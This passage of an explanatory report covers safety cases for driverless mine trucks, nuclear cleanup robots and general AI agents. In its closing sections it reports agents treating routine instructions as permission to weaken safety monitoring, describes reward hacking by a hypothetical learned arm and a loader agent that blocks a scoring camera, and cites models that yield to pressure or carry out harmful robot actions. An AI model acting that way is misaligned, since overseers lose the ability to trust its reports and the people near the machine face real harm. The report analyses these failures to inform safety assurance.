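All these values are assumptions. They give about 4.1 lost truck-hours a day. If each truck runs for 20 hours a day, the fleet works 500 truck-hours and loses 0.8% of them. With 290-tonne loads and two trips an hour, the loss is about 2,400 of 290,000 tonnes a day. The real loss would be smaller if trucks already queue at the excavators, because they would have spent some of the lost time queuing anyway.

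| Change to the assumptions | Truck hours lost per day | Share of fleet time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1 | 0.8% |
| One release in ten needs someone to drive out, which takes 30 minutes | 6.3 | 1.3% |
| The whole fleet stops twice a day | 14.2 | 2.8% |
| Every stop needs a release, including six short traffic stops per truck per hour at 1 minute each | 54.1 | 10.8% |

The last row shows why a mine should not require confirmation after every stop. Controllers would have to make 3,000 extra checks a day, which would take 50 hours and occupy more than two people around the clock. The third row suggests that a mine with a poor network should repair the network before changing the rule.

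To apply the reasonably practicable test, the mine compares this cost with the harm the rule would prevent. At an invented A$600 per truck hour, the first row costs about A$900,000 a year. If the old rule would lead to one death every 50 years, and the mine values preventing a death at A$6 million, the benefit is A$120,000 a year and the cost is 7.5 times as high. With one death every ten years, the cost would be 1.5 times the benefit.

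The law sets no multiple at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate, and the public incident data cannot show which death rate is more accurate. A mine should therefore be cautious about rejecting the rule, and could first look for a cheaper version. For example, better cameras that halved the wait for single trucks would save 1.7 hours a day. If the mine still rejects the rule, it should keep the calculation so that an investigator or a court can check it.

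### Changes to the map and the software

A specification can become wrong without anybody editing it. The NSW Resources Regulator warns mines against expanding their use of autonomous machines without reassessing the risks. The number of dozers at Wilpinjong grew in this way while the barrier between them and the excavator stayed the same. A specification should therefore state how many machines it covers, so that adding one requires a review.

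The Western Australian code lists, as a scenario to consider, a virtual intersection that is added to the map but not built on the ground. A mine can prevent this by keeping a new road closed in the control system until a named person has inspected it and signed for it. The inspection delays production by perhaps half an hour. An excavator may move several times a shift, so its operator could confirm changes to the lane beside it by radio instead.

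For software changes, the code asks for change logs and for tests that mines can trace to a particular version. The Global Mining Guidelines Group also asks for an analysis of what the change could affect, a way to roll it back, and a decision about who needs retraining. The mine can install the update on one truck in a closed area, repeat the restart tests there, and then install it on the rest of the fleet. Waiting prolongs the risk if the update repairs a dangerous fault, so the mine also needs a faster procedure for urgent changes, with lower speeds or fewer people in the zone until the tests are complete.

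A mine can choose the right tests for an update only if it knows what changed. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues say mines put considerable effort into testing updates partly because manufacturers give them limited information. No manufacturer appears to have answered this criticism publicly. The closest thing to a reply is from GMG, which told Mining Magazine that suppliers and mines need secure channels for discussing matters such as the remaining risks. GMG's 2023 guideline also has a section on release notes for upgrades.

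The guideline is only a partial answer because following it is voluntary. Caterpillar, Komatsu and other manufacturers took part, but the steering committee came from mining companies and a consultancy, so the guideline is better evidence of what customers want than of what suppliers have agreed to provide. A buyer should make the release notes a contract requirement and have them cover every change to braking, detection, modes or restarts, however small the supplier thinks it is.

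### Does the guidance neglect people?

Burgess-Limerick and colleagues argue that existing standards and guidance pay too little attention to how people and machines work together. They want suppliers to provide a plan for this, as the US Department of Defense requires of its programme managers. The plan would cover staffing, choice of personnel, training, design of screens and controls, safety and health.

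The criticism is fair for the older documents. The Western Australian code mentions human factors in several places, but it does not apply to remote operations centres, where many controllers now work. The New South Wales guideline's list of what a risk assessment should consider includes topics from mine design to cybersecurity but omits a controller's workload.

The Global Mining Guidelines Group had partly addressed the criticism a few months earlier in its 2023 guideline, which recommends a similar plan and has an appendix on it. But the guideline's main table of human factors is a short list of topics, such as alarms and ergonomics, with no limits on workload.

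A mine can find its own limits by trial. At Northparkes one person could control four loaders, but the crews found this too tiring and settled on three. For the restart rule, a mine could measure how long controllers take to confirm that an area is clear at the start and end of a shift, and reduce the number of trucks per controller if they start rushing the checks.

### Assembling the argument

A safety argument starts with a claim about a particular place and system, such as "In the north pit, with up to 25 trucks on this software version, the risk of a truck moving into a person is as low as reasonably practicable." The mine then divides this into smaller claims that evidence can support or refute.

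| Claim | Evidence | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| No truck restarts by itself after a long stop or a lost link | Test results for this version and a log of every restart | One such restart |
| Controllers look before they confirm | A survey of camera coverage and results with dummies | Missed dummies, or confirmations within a second or two |
| Every road on the map matches the ground | A signed inspection for each new road | A truck on a road that nobody signed for |
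| Trucks slow down before a wet ramp | Rain gauge and speed logs | A slide at or below the wet limit |

The last column makes the argument useful after the trucks start work. The Global Mining Guidelines Group advises mines to keep a live log of hazards and assumptions, and to have the system collect the figures automatically where possible so that nobody has to notice and report each event. If a figure disproves a claim, the mine should restrict the trucks until it has corrected the specification or found new evidence.

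GMG expects both the supplier and the mine to write a safety case, because each has evidence that the other lacks. The supplier can show that the software carries out the restart rule, but only the mine can show that its cameras cover the ground around a truck wherever it might stop.

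## Building a safety case for a nuclear cleanup robot

The company that holds a British nuclear site's licence, such as Sellafield Ltd, must satisfy itself that a robot's safety case is sound. It may then have to satisfy the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the independent safety regulator. A contractor can build the robot and even lead the work on the safety case, but according to ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), the licensee remains legally accountable. An investigator at a nuclear site therefore has less excuse than one at a mine for treating a supplier's code as someone else's responsibility.

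ONR sets goals and leaves the design to the licensee. The main goal is to meet the same legal test that mines face, which the nuclear industry calls ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). Anderson and Dennis (2023), in *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments*, explain that a licensee can pass this test by following established good practice, and that it calculates costs and benefits only where no such practice fits. There is little established practice for AI on nuclear sites, so a licensee that wants to use AI has more to prove.

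The licensee must also compare the robot with other ways of doing the job. Anderson and Dennis accept that a prototype may be a poor choice for today's task and still be worth deploying for its long-term benefits. A reviewer should ask what those benefits are, because otherwise this argument could justify almost any prototype.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

Nuclear safety cases consist of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that a reviewer could dispute, such as "the arm cannot break the glovebox". Evidence is a test result, a calculation or a record, and the argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

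ONR/Environment Agency's *Pilot of a regulatory sandbox on artificial intelligence in the nuclear sector* includes a framework by Adelard, a safety consultancy. It starts from the claim that a system is acceptably safe, secure and environmentally sound. No test can show that directly, so the argument replaces it with smaller claims:

1. The requirements cover what matters for safety, security and the environment.
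2. A system that met those requirements would be acceptably safe.
3. This system meets them when it starts work.
4. It will keep meeting them.

A specification failure usually invalidates the first or second claim, while a worn-out motor would invalidate the third or fourth. The first two are harder to support because testing a robot against its requirements cannot reveal a requirement that nobody wrote. The crawler that got stuck at Fukushima in 2015 was ready for the gaps its planners had simulated, but the real gap was larger.

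### More harm, more proof

Vega, a robot used at Dounreay in Scotland, had a relatively simple safety case, according to RAIN (2022), a British research programme on nuclear robots. The only significant hazard was that the robot itself would become contaminated.

If a robot could hurt somebody, the licensee has to show how reliable its protection is. The international standard IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level, or SIL. For protection that a site needs no more than once a year, a SIL 1 function must fail less than one time in 10, a SIL 2 function less than one time in 100, and so on up to SIL 4. A simple formula gives the reliability a site needs:

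p = F / D

- *p* is the highest acceptable chance that the protection fails when the robot needs it.
- *F* is the number of accidents per year that the site would tolerate.
- *D* is the number per year that would happen without the protection.

Suppose a robot would hit something once a year if nothing stopped it. If a collision would give a worker a small radiation dose, the site might tolerate one every 50 years. Then *p* is 0.02, which calls for SIL 1. If the same collision could split a waste container, the site might tolerate one every 5,000 years. Then *p* is 0.0002, which calls for SIL 3. The tolerable rates are invented, but they show how the same robot can need protection that is 100 times as reliable in a room where it could split a waste container.

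Anderson and Dennis describe two kinds of support for a claim in a safety case. The first, "production excellence", shows that the developers controlled how the software was designed and checked. The second is a set of independent confidence-building measures, in which people other than the developers check the test programme and the finished software on its real hardware.

### The robot in the storage pond

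Anderson and Dennis wrote a safety case for a hypothetical robot, based very loosely on a real floating one. The robot's job is to survey a pond where spent reactor fuel lies under more than 10 metres of water. ONR and Sellafield Ltd commented on the case. Some of its entries are placeholders because the robot has no test reports.

The safety case's top claim is that the robot is adequately safe for its job, and the claims below it cover the choice of robot, the hazards, the safety requirements, the design, the site's safety management and the relevant standards. Possible hazards include contaminated splashes from the propellers, a hydrogen explosion at the surface, and a breakdown that leaves the robot where nobody can retrieve it. The paper works through only one, a collision with the pond or its contents. It estimates that a collision would give a dose of under 2 millisieverts, which is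 less than the average person in Britain receives from all sources in a year. The same protection would be suitable for doses up to 20 millisieverts.

The first of two methods for preventing a collision uses whiskers all around the robot. When a whisker touches something, it presses a small switch that opens a relay and cuts power to the propellers. The robot can navigate with any software, including learned components, because the safety claim depends on the whiskers and the relay. Anderson and Dennis are "reasonably certain" that a site could use this method now.

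The specification must also cover the length of the whiskers. A floating robot keeps drifting after its propellers stop, so the whiskers have to be longer than the distance it drifts from top speed. If somebody later fitted stronger propellers, the robot could hit the wall even with every part working. Cutting the power may also leave the robot stranded, which is another hazard on the list.

The navigation software still affects how often the robot collides, even though the collision claim does not rest on it. Suppose the whiskers fail in one contact out of 50. A robot that heads for a wall once a year would collide about once every 50 years, but one that does so every day would collide about seven times a year. Anderson and Dennis therefore want the safety case to include at least a minimal claim that the robot will not rely on its guard too often. They also worry that frequent stops would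 wear out the parts or tempt operators to disable them.

The second method lets the robot steer away or reverse:

1. A learned image classifier looks for obstacles, while an ultrasonic or laser sensor with conventional software also checks for them.
2. If either one detects a likely collision, a separate controller responds.
3. The controller chooses an action from a set of written rules.
4. A timer checks that the action happens soon enough. If it doesn't, the robot stops completely, as in the first method.

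The collision claim depends on the conventional sensor, the rules and the control equations. The classifier can add a warning but cannot cancel one, so the case still holds even if the classifier misses every obstacle. However, a false warning might make the robot swerve into something, so the rules need to check that the escape route is clear.

Anderson and Dennis prefer written rules because a program called a model checker can search every state the rules allow for a dangerous one. They say the methodology already exists but needs new tools. The existing framework, MCAPL, is academic software that depends on the Java programming language, and they know of no tool that can check both the actual program and its time limits. Their claim that the methodology exists is mostly fair, but a model checker can show only that the program follows its rules, and a person still has to decide whether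 the rules suit the pond.

### A verified stop on a real robot

In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) built a simpler version of the second method on a small four-wheeled robot. Ordinary navigation software drove the robot between three inspection points and back. A separate program, written in MCAPL's rule language, served only to stop the robot immediately if an obstacle came within 5 centimetres.

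The model checker proved that whenever the program believes an obstacle is too close, it eventually believes the robot has stopped. The proof concerns only what the program believes, so it does not cover a laser sensor that misses an obstacle. "Eventually" also sets no time limit. A robot moving at half a metre per second covers 5 centimetres in a tenth of a second, so a stop that came a full second later would satisfy the proof but not prevent the collision.

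Tests partly fill this gap. In the laboratory, the researchers moved cones and barrels from their mapped positions, sometimes while the robot was driving, and it stopped every time. In a simulated nuclear waste store, the stop triggered so often that the researchers had to adjust the navigation software, and it still triggered several times after that. Benjumea and colleagues take these results as evidence that the stop works and is necessary. The simulation also shows that a robot can depend on its stop much more often than a designer would like.

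The robot starts driving again by itself when the stop signals cease, much like a haul truck in exception mode. The researchers also verified a model of the code that switches between driving and stopping, but in that model a stop lasts until a message cancels it, so the proof does not cover a restart caused by the signals ceasing. Anyone adapting the design should decide whether a person must release the robot before it moves again, and then test what happens if the safety program crashes.

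Benjumea and colleagues also acknowledge that the navigation software and the safety program shared a computer and a laser sensor, so one fault could disable both. They add that stopping the robot near a hazard does not guarantee a safe state.

### SACE and the robotic glovebox

A glovebox is a sealed box with built-in gloves that let a worker handle radioactive material inside. Sellafield has more than 300 of them, according to the engineering company AtkinsRéalis. Using robots for this work is appealing because a sharp object can cut through a glove and into the worker's hand.

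The University of York publishes a method called Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE). Its users first define what the machine may decide and where it will work, then look at how its parts could fail. The table shows the main steps with illustrative entries for a glovebox arm.

| Step | What the team has to settle | Example for a glovebox arm |
|---|---|---|
| Operating context | What the machine can decide, the conditions it works in and the situations it will meet | The arm identifies, picks up and moves loose objects under fixed lighting, and sometimes drops one |
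| Hazardous scenarios | Which decisions could cause harm in those situations | The arm swings a sharp piece of pipe past a glove |
| Safe operating concept | How the machine must behave to stay safe enough | The arm keeps sharp objects 20 cm from the gloves, and lowers them if it loses sight of them |
| Evidence | Whether the finished design behaves that way, including outside its planned conditions | Trials with dim lights, dirty cameras and unfamiliar objects |

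Like STPA, this approach can find harm that occurs when every part works, such as the pipe tearing the glove.

In *Implementing autonomy in nuclear robotics* (2024), Mulvana, Marsland, Boden and three colleagues applied SACE to a real project, a robotic glovebox that would use AI to help prepare and process nuclear material. One reason for the project was a shortage of trained operators. The design was at an early stage, so the safety case set out what the team would have to prove but did not yet include evidence from a working glovebox. The team gave its case to ONR as an example for the 2023 regulatory sandbox.

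### York's arm that learns by trial and error

*Assuring AI in nuclear decommissioning* (Imrie and Stefanakos, 2025) describes a later York project that used a mock glovebox with a working industrial arm, a two-finger gripper and a 3D camera on each side. The team printed imitation fuel pellets and put up a makeshift "glass wall" to cause problems for the cameras. The software could practise many more times in a simulated copy than on the real arm.

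The software used reinforcement learning. At each step, it chooses a movement and receives a number called a reward, and over many attempts it learns which movements bring the highest total. Formally, it looks for the policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation, that maximises

E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

- *r₀*, *r₁* and so on are the rewards at each step.
- *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.
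- *E* means the average over many attempts.

The team began its safety analysis by working out how each of the arm's functions could fail, what would happen if it did and how severe that would be. It then examined the learned controller with a hazard study for software. According to the University of York's *Showcasing Safe AI in Nuclear Decommissioning* (2025), the results of the hazard study determine the safety requirements for the learned component. Analysts in such studies typically ask what would happen if a command were missing, unwanted, early, late or wrong. If the command to close the gripper came late, for instance, the arm might knock a pellet across the box.

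The arm had to identify objects correctly and put them in the right place, handle them safely, finish its tasks reliably, and leave the glovebox and its layout intact. The team linked each requirement to how serious a violation would be.

The next step is to turn such requirements into rewards or limits on motion. Neither of York's accounts gives the reward terms, the limits or any test results, so this example is invented. Suppose an arm earns 10 points for each object it sorts and loses 50 each time it touches the wall. If it moves quickly, it sorts 12 objects an hour but touches the wall on one object in 50, so it averages 108 points an hour. If it moves carefully, it sorts 10 objects an hour without touching the wall and earns 100 points. Training would favour the quick policy, which touches the wall about once every four hours. The designers would have to raise the penalty above about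 83 points for training to favour the careful policy.

This would be a specification failure in the objective, because the software would have learned exactly what the reward encouraged. *RL-STPA* (2026), a study of hazard analysis for reinforcement learning, notes that the reward function "implicitly defines all objectives, including safety". If the reward function omits a hazard, the software receives no penalty for it and so isn't trained to avoid it.

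The software cannot exceed a physical or hard-wired limit on motion to earn more reward. AWE (2019), which builds Britain's nuclear warheads, listed several such limits for a remotely operated glovebox arm, including mechanical stops, limits on speed and force, and joint sensors that stop the arm when it touches something unexpectedly. AWE also wanted to keep the safety circuits separate from those that run the arm. An arm controlled by learned software could use the same limits, and would need them even if its rewards were well chosen.

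York is adapting AMLAS, another of its methods, from learned components in general to reinforcement learning. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) demonstrates the adapted method on a delivery vehicle and raises a problem that also applies to a glovebox arm. Developers usually choose the training data before they train a model, but in reinforcement learning the reward also shapes the data, because it influences which actions the software tries. An arm with a heavy penalty for approaching the wall may get little practice at recovering when it ends up there.

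One of York's assumptions, that somebody has already disentangled the objects, would be hard to keep on a real site. Some of Sellafield's gloveboxes are up to 60 years old and may contain contaminated pipework, cables and sharp objects, according to *RrOBO*, a UK government news story. Cables tangle, so a person or another machine would have to separate them first, and that job needs its own safety case.

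York also assumed that the autonomous system is solely responsible for safety, with no manual correction and no outside sensors. That assumption is useful for analysis because it exposes everything the learned software would have to get right. It would be a poor basis for deployment and is almost the opposite of what was recommended in the regulators' sandbox.

### The 2023 sandbox

A regulatory sandbox lets companies and regulators discuss a new technology before anyone asks for permission to use it. ONR and the Environment Agency, which regulates radioactive waste in England, ran their first sandbox with a government grant of £170,950, according to ONR's *Outcomes of nuclear AI regulatory sandbox pilot published*. Industry paid for Adelard's mock safety cases. In a first workshop, participants used these cases to choose four difficult topics for each of two applications. They then examined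 the topics in longer sessions.

In the first application, AI would help find defects in a plant's structure. Human inspectors detect around 90% of them. The AI could first suggest where to look, and might later decide which parts inspectors could skip.

The second was a robotic glovebox for highly radioactive material. A person could control the arms while the AI resisted dangerous movements, or the AI could do the whole job while a person supervised remotely. The main hazards were a leak and harm to the operator.

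The group concluded that nobody could yet quantify the reliability of an AI component. Where a failure could be serious, the ONR/Environment Agency report recommends assuming that the component will fail, with a probability of 1. The rest of the system then has to prevent the harm. The most important change would be to replace the glovebox with a container that could withstand any force the arm could exert. Another option was to weaken the arm.

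The strong container makes sense for a new plant but not for hundreds of old gloveboxes. According to the report, some controls would be hard to add to existing equipment. At an old glovebox, the licensee would have to rely more on a weaker arm, which might not be able to lift or cut everything inside.

A strong container also does not stop an arm from putting the right material in the wrong place. Participants listed criticality, an accidental nuclear chain reaction, as a possible risk, and putting too much fissile material together is one way to cause it. A whisker or a force limit would not detect that. A scale under each bin might help, but only if weight is a good guide to the contents. Assuming that the AI will fail is therefore a good rule for harms that a simple device can detect, but it is not enough where preventing harm depends on recognising an object correctly.

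Testing cannot easily fill that gap. To be 95% confident that an arm misplaces fewer than one object in 1,000, a team needs about 3,000 placements in a row without a mistake. At ten minutes each, that takes 500 hours. A target of fewer than one in 10,000 takes 5,000 hours, or about seven months of nonstop testing. The objects, lighting and cameras must also match those in the real glovebox. When a site moves an AI system to a new operation, the regulators advise assuming that its old training data is no longer adequate, and much of the testing would probably have to be repeated.

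Other conclusions would be familiar to mine operators. The glovebox should enter a safe state automatically when something goes wrong and give the operator enough time to decide what to do. The site should introduce the AI in stages and monitor it for gradual changes, such as those caused by an ageing motor. Unexpected amounts of dust or waste could mean that the arm is doing its job badly.

The group also wanted developers to lock the software before use. It thought a system that keeps learning could help with tasks unrelated to safety, but that a licensee would be unlikely to justify using one for a task that affects safety. York's arm could in principle meet the locking condition if its training ended before deployment.

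These findings came from two examples, and ONR and the Environment Agency did not adopt them as formal positions. They are still the clearest public guide to the questions a licensee should expect.

### What has changed since

ONR led a second sandbox, which ended in March 2026. It examined AI that reads X-ray images of welds, and AI that helps sort intermediate-level waste from less radioactive low-level waste. Both applications used software that learns from labelled examples and stops learning before use. The project did not cover reinforcement learning, so it provides little evidence about an arm like York's.

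The project found no fundamental reason why the two applications would be incompatible with existing regulation. ONR added that the detailed design of each would still have to meet the requirements. It also advised against repeating every test after every change, and suggested that licensees first assess what the change could affect. This would make updates more practical, but it relies on someone judging the effects correctly, and the 2023 report warns that new data can greatly affect an AI system's performance.

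ONR also summarised a research report it had commissioned, published in April 2026. Researchers have still not found a suitable way to assure the safety of AI whose failure would have significant consequences. According to the report, combining AI with other technology is more promising, and ONR now sees signs that a suitable overall design could make some applications safe enough. The reasoning behind the pond robot's whiskers is similar.

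The sites have made faster progress with robots that people control. In March 2025 operators in Whitehaven used live video and a secure network to drive a four-legged Spot robot at Sellafield from outside the site, according to the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority's *Sellafield Ltd and AtkinsRéalis reach new robotics milestone*. The authority called this an industry first, but its announcement does not cover what the robot does if the link fails. Sitting down may be safe in an empty corridor, but in a doorway the robot could block the people sent to collect it.

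Later that year, Sellafield used a remotely controlled arm in two active gloveboxes. AtkinsRéalis, which led the safety case, reports that the arm did a complex series of tasks and the boxes stayed sealed, and it recommends using the arm in more gloveboxes. This work is better evidence than a laboratory trial because the boxes were radioactive and the safety case had to support real work. It shows that a site can safely put a powerful arm in a glovebox, but it doesn't show that software can decide where the arm should move.

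### Has a site accepted an autonomous robot for hazardous work?

No public case described here shows a licensee relying on a robot's own decisions to prevent serious harm.

| Case | What controls the robot | How far it has gone |
|---|---|---|
| Pond robot | Learned and rule-based software | Hypothetical design |
| Safe-ROS | Navigation software with a separate stop | Simulation and laboratory |
| AI glovebox in the SACE study | AI, with details still to settle | Early design |
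| York's arm | Reinforcement learning | Simulation and mock glovebox |
| Spot at Sellafield | Operators outside the site | Trial on a nuclear site |
| Glovebox arm at Sellafield | Operators nearby | Work in two active gloveboxes |

An unpublished case may exist, since licensees do not publish every safety case and defence sites have reasons to publish less. But ONR would probably know of an important case, and in April 2026 it wrote that there were "only limited examples" of AI in operation at nuclear installations, particularly for functions related to safety.

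The answer also depends on what counts as autonomous. Spot balances and places its own feet while a person steers, so software already makes small decisions on a nuclear site. Nuclear Engineering International's *Simulators and waste handling* describes an industrial arm at Sellafield that unbolts waste containers, bolts them shut again and swabs them for contamination. The work is hazardous and highly automated, but an arm that repeats a known task on a standard container makes few decisions.

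A site could also accept an autonomous robot without accepting any claim about its autonomy. If whiskers made every collision harmless, the licensee could let learned software steer, and ONR would have little reason to object. This is probably the quickest route to deployment, and the robot could do useful work. But other sites would learn very little about the software from the deployment, beyond the fact that the whiskers were good enough.

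There is no way to assure AI where failure would be serious, and a more welcoming regulator cannot solve that technical problem. Some people in the industry have blamed the regulator for slow progress. At the 2019 workshop that Luckcuck reported, participants described a stand-off in which people thought operators did not want autonomy and ONR would not readily permit it. Paolo Picca, ONR's innovation lead, told Hall in *Exploring AI in nuclear regulation* that regulators are often more open to new ideas than companies expect, and the two sandboxes support his claim.

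Pressure to use robots is growing. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority aims by 2030 to halve the number of high-hazard decommissioning activities that people carry out directly, according to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Innovative use of robots and unmanned aerial vehicles at Sellafield*. Remotely controlled robots could meet that target without autonomy, but they still need trained operators.

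Software that advises an operator is a more likely next step than a fully autonomous arm. The UK Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA) describes early work with its partners on software that detects sharp objects in gloveboxes. The software could start by highlighting these objects on the operator's screen. If the site recorded every object the software missed and the operator caught, it would begin to collect the evidence needed to support a claim about the software.

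## Deciding whether to deploy a more general agent

A supervisor can ask a loader driver to clear the spilled rock around the crusher before the shift ends, and the driver will work out the rest. A driverless haul truck cannot take an instruction like that, but a general agent (an AI system that takes open-ended instructions and plans its own steps) might be able to. It would have to decide what counts as spilled rock, choose a route, notice who is in the way and judge when the job is finished.

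Developers build these agents in two main ways. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements directly. A general language model, of the kind behind chatbots, processes the images and moves the robot by calling ready-made programs or writing its own. Either way, the agent is hard to specify because one model can do many jobs that nobody programmed individually.

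### What a specification can no longer list

The STPA example for haulage worked because a control room and a truck exchange only a few commands, so analysts could ask how each one might cause harm. An agent that writes its own programs has no short list of commands to check. Analysts can still list the machine's physical capabilities, such as its speed and lifting capacity, and the other systems it can log into, so the hazard analysis has to start with those.

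A robot may also have no written objective, because many robots learn a job from demonstrations. A person drives the robot through the job hundreds of times by remote control, and engineers train a model on the recordings, as Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* explains. If every demonstration took place in an empty yard, the recordings contain no example of waiting for somebody to walk past. A model can also learn a job too narrowly. When researchers gave the robot model in *Leap-VLA* (2026) a changed task, it typically failed by going back to the task it had trained on.

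Updating a general agent's language model can change all of its behavior at once. XDOF, a robotics company, tests language models on a real two-armed robot, with 30 attempts at each of 16 tasks. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of attempts and that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 41.2% two months later. That is a large improvement, but it also means that at least a fifth of the outcomes changed. A truck manufacturer can write in its release notes that braking has changed, but nobody can write an equivalent list of changes for a new language model.

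The copy test still works for classifying incidents, but the investigator has to run the flawless copy many times because a general agent may act differently each time it gets the same images and instruction. If the copy repeats the harmful action in 12 of 100 runs, the incident is a specification failure, with roughly a 12% chance of recurring whenever the same conditions return. If the copy never repeats it in 100 runs, the true chance could still be as high as 3%.

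### Why a site might want one

Many of the recorded failures happened because the specification left something out. No rule required the dozer at Wilpinjong to stop when it hit something. The driverless drill crossed a line of cones because it could not recognise cones. Trucks drove onto wet ramps at dry-road speeds and braked for tumbleweed. Slides on wet roads and crossings made up more than half of the incidents in Western Australia's public summaries, and an experienced driver might have anticipated many of them.

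There is usually a narrower fix than a general agent. For example, a rain gauge can trigger a lower speed limit, and a seat sensor can keep a truck away from an unattended excavator. These fixes are cheaper and far easier to test, but a mine can add them only for omissions that somebody has already noticed, often because of an accident. A machine that recognised people, water and cones without a rule for each might also cope with omissions nobody has noticed yet. Recognition would not always have been enough, though, because in several of the crossings the truck detected the other vehicle but was too close or too fast to stop.

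Current models are good at recognising hazards when asked. *Look Before You Jump In* (2026) tested twelve language-model agents on household scenes in which a harmless-sounding instruction would cause harm, such as closing a microwave door while a cat is in the way. When asked directly, ten of the twelve each classed more than 87% of the hazardous instructions as risky.

Language models are getting better at controlling robots. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) compared GPT-6 Astra with a conventional control program on a two-armed robot that had to select the right object. On the harder version of the test, the language model succeeded 90% of the time and the conventional program 30%. Toropov published the test for Toloka, which sells AI datasets, and the test covers only one robot.

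In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), language models controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints. Each model had five practice attempts at each of ten tasks and could keep the notes and programs it wrote. It then made ten scored attempts at each task, in rooms with new layouts and lighting. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 61 successes in 100 scored attempts, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43.

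The average hides large differences between tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every attempt at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part on a conveyor, but in only 31 of the 70 attempts at other tasks. All the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none finished with any laundry in the washing machine. For a site that wants an agent to pick up loose, tangled waste, the laundry results are more relevant than the piano results.

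*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced a new vision-language-action model from Google DeepMind. The best result from a workplace is a proof of concept on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid robot running Google's models picked metal brackets out of bins and sorted them into containers in the order the line needed. It succeeded 96% of the time, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026).

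Google did not disclose the number of attempts, the length of the trial or the speed of the line. If the robot made 50 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be from 87% to 99%. With 500 attempts, the range would be 94% to 97%. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) gives lower success rates for other tasks, with 93% for closing a toolbox lid, 75% for taking down a hanging mug and 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan.

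Anyone who rejects general agents because of today's scores may have to reconsider soon. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks the share of tasks in five benchmarks that the best model completes at least 80% of the time. That share took a year to rise from 17% to 25%, then rose to 43% in the next three months.

### Doing the wrong job well

A more capable agent can still misread how much an instruction allows. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its software agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring.

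The near miss of December 2019, in which staff released two trucks by deactivating a parked vehicle, shows how this could happen at a mine. Suppose a controller told an agent with access to the same system to get the two trucks moving again. Deactivating the vehicle would be quick and effective, but the instruction doesn't mention the people walking towards the trucks.

An agent may also find an unintended solution, which scores well without achieving what the score was supposed to measure. Suppose the mine checks the crusher job with a camera and scores the agent on how little loose rock the camera shows. The agent can remove the rock, push it behind a wall or park the loader in front of the camera. All three earn the full score, and parking the loader is fastest. The error is in the objective, as it was with the hypothetical glovebox arm that touched the wall because its reward made that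 worthwhile.

The risk grows with the number of plans a machine can consider. Suppose one plan in 1,000 fools the camera. Engineers who write ten fixed routines have about a 1% chance of including such a plan, and they would probably notice it in testing. An agent that compares 1,000 plans has about a 63% chance of finding at least one. The calculation treats plans as random draws, which they are not, but considering more plans does raise the risk. A second camera behind the wall would help, but the agent could still find a plan that fools both.

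People can also pressure an agent into a bad decision. *SayDo* (2026) cites earlier studies in which language models changed correct answers under mild social pressure and took harmful actions under pressure to perform. A supervisor who is behind schedule may well tell an agent to stop checking and finish the job, so a site should include that instruction in its tests.

### Outside the conditions it trained on

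Researchers can measure how a robot performs when its surroundings differ from those it was trained in. A common benchmark, LIBERO, consists of simulated tabletop tasks such as placing a bottle in a basket. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) varied these tasks in seven ways, including moving the camera, changing the arm's starting position, rewording the instructions and changing the lighting. Each kind of change caused its own typical errors. For example, moving the camera made robots misjudge where objects were, and adding extra objects interfered with object recognition.

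*IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested six publicly released robot models on standard tasks and altered versions of them. On the standard tasks, the models averaged between 96.5% and 98.1%, so a buyer could hardly tell them apart. With the camera moved, the average across the six fell to 58%, and the lowest score was 40%. With changes to the robot, the average fell to 60%. Another test, *RoboSeed* (2026), found a similar pattern in a different model, which succeeded in 97% of the standard tasks but only 61% of those in which the robot started from a different position. Changes in lighting reduced its success rate very little.

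That last result does not carry over to other models. The model in *Leap-VLA* did worst under extreme lighting, where it succeeded 53.5% of the time. A site therefore has to find the weaknesses of the model it plans to use. These changes would be common at sites, because rough roads shake cameras loose and workers refit them at slightly different angles.

Real robots have the same problem. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) describes a robot whose cameras were in positions it had not trained on. With ordinary training, it put headphones on a stand in 5 of 30 attempts. With a new training method, it succeeded in 14 of 30, and in all 30 attempts at an easier task with a laptop lid. *RobustVLA* (2025) found that slightly miscalibrated motors, an unsteady data link or a small motor delay caused large failures in standard models. A robot working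 in a reactor at the end of a long cable could have all three problems.

Most of these failures would be harmless in themselves, because the benchmarks count any unfinished task as a failure. For a safety case, what a robot does after it goes wrong matters more. In the failed runs that *Leap-VLA* illustrates, the robot carried on until it reached the step limit. The benchmark did not reward it for stopping to ask for help, which could be the most valuable thing it does on a real site.

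### Recognising a hazard and going ahead anyway

Although agents recognise most hazards, only two of the twelve in *Look Before You Jump In* refused in more than 70% of the hazardous episodes when they controlled the robot themselves. The agents did the most harm when only the image showed the danger. In about half of the harmful episodes, the agent never mentioned the victim or the hazard. In the rest, it mentioned one or the other but still caused harm.

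*SayDo* cites a 2026 study that found the same gap, in which models refused a harmful instruction in a chat but carried it out when they were controlling a robot. It isn't clear why. Having to choose movements may keep a model from considering whether to move at all, but neither source establishes this. An agent's answers to questions about hazards are therefore poor evidence of what it will do with a loader at a site.

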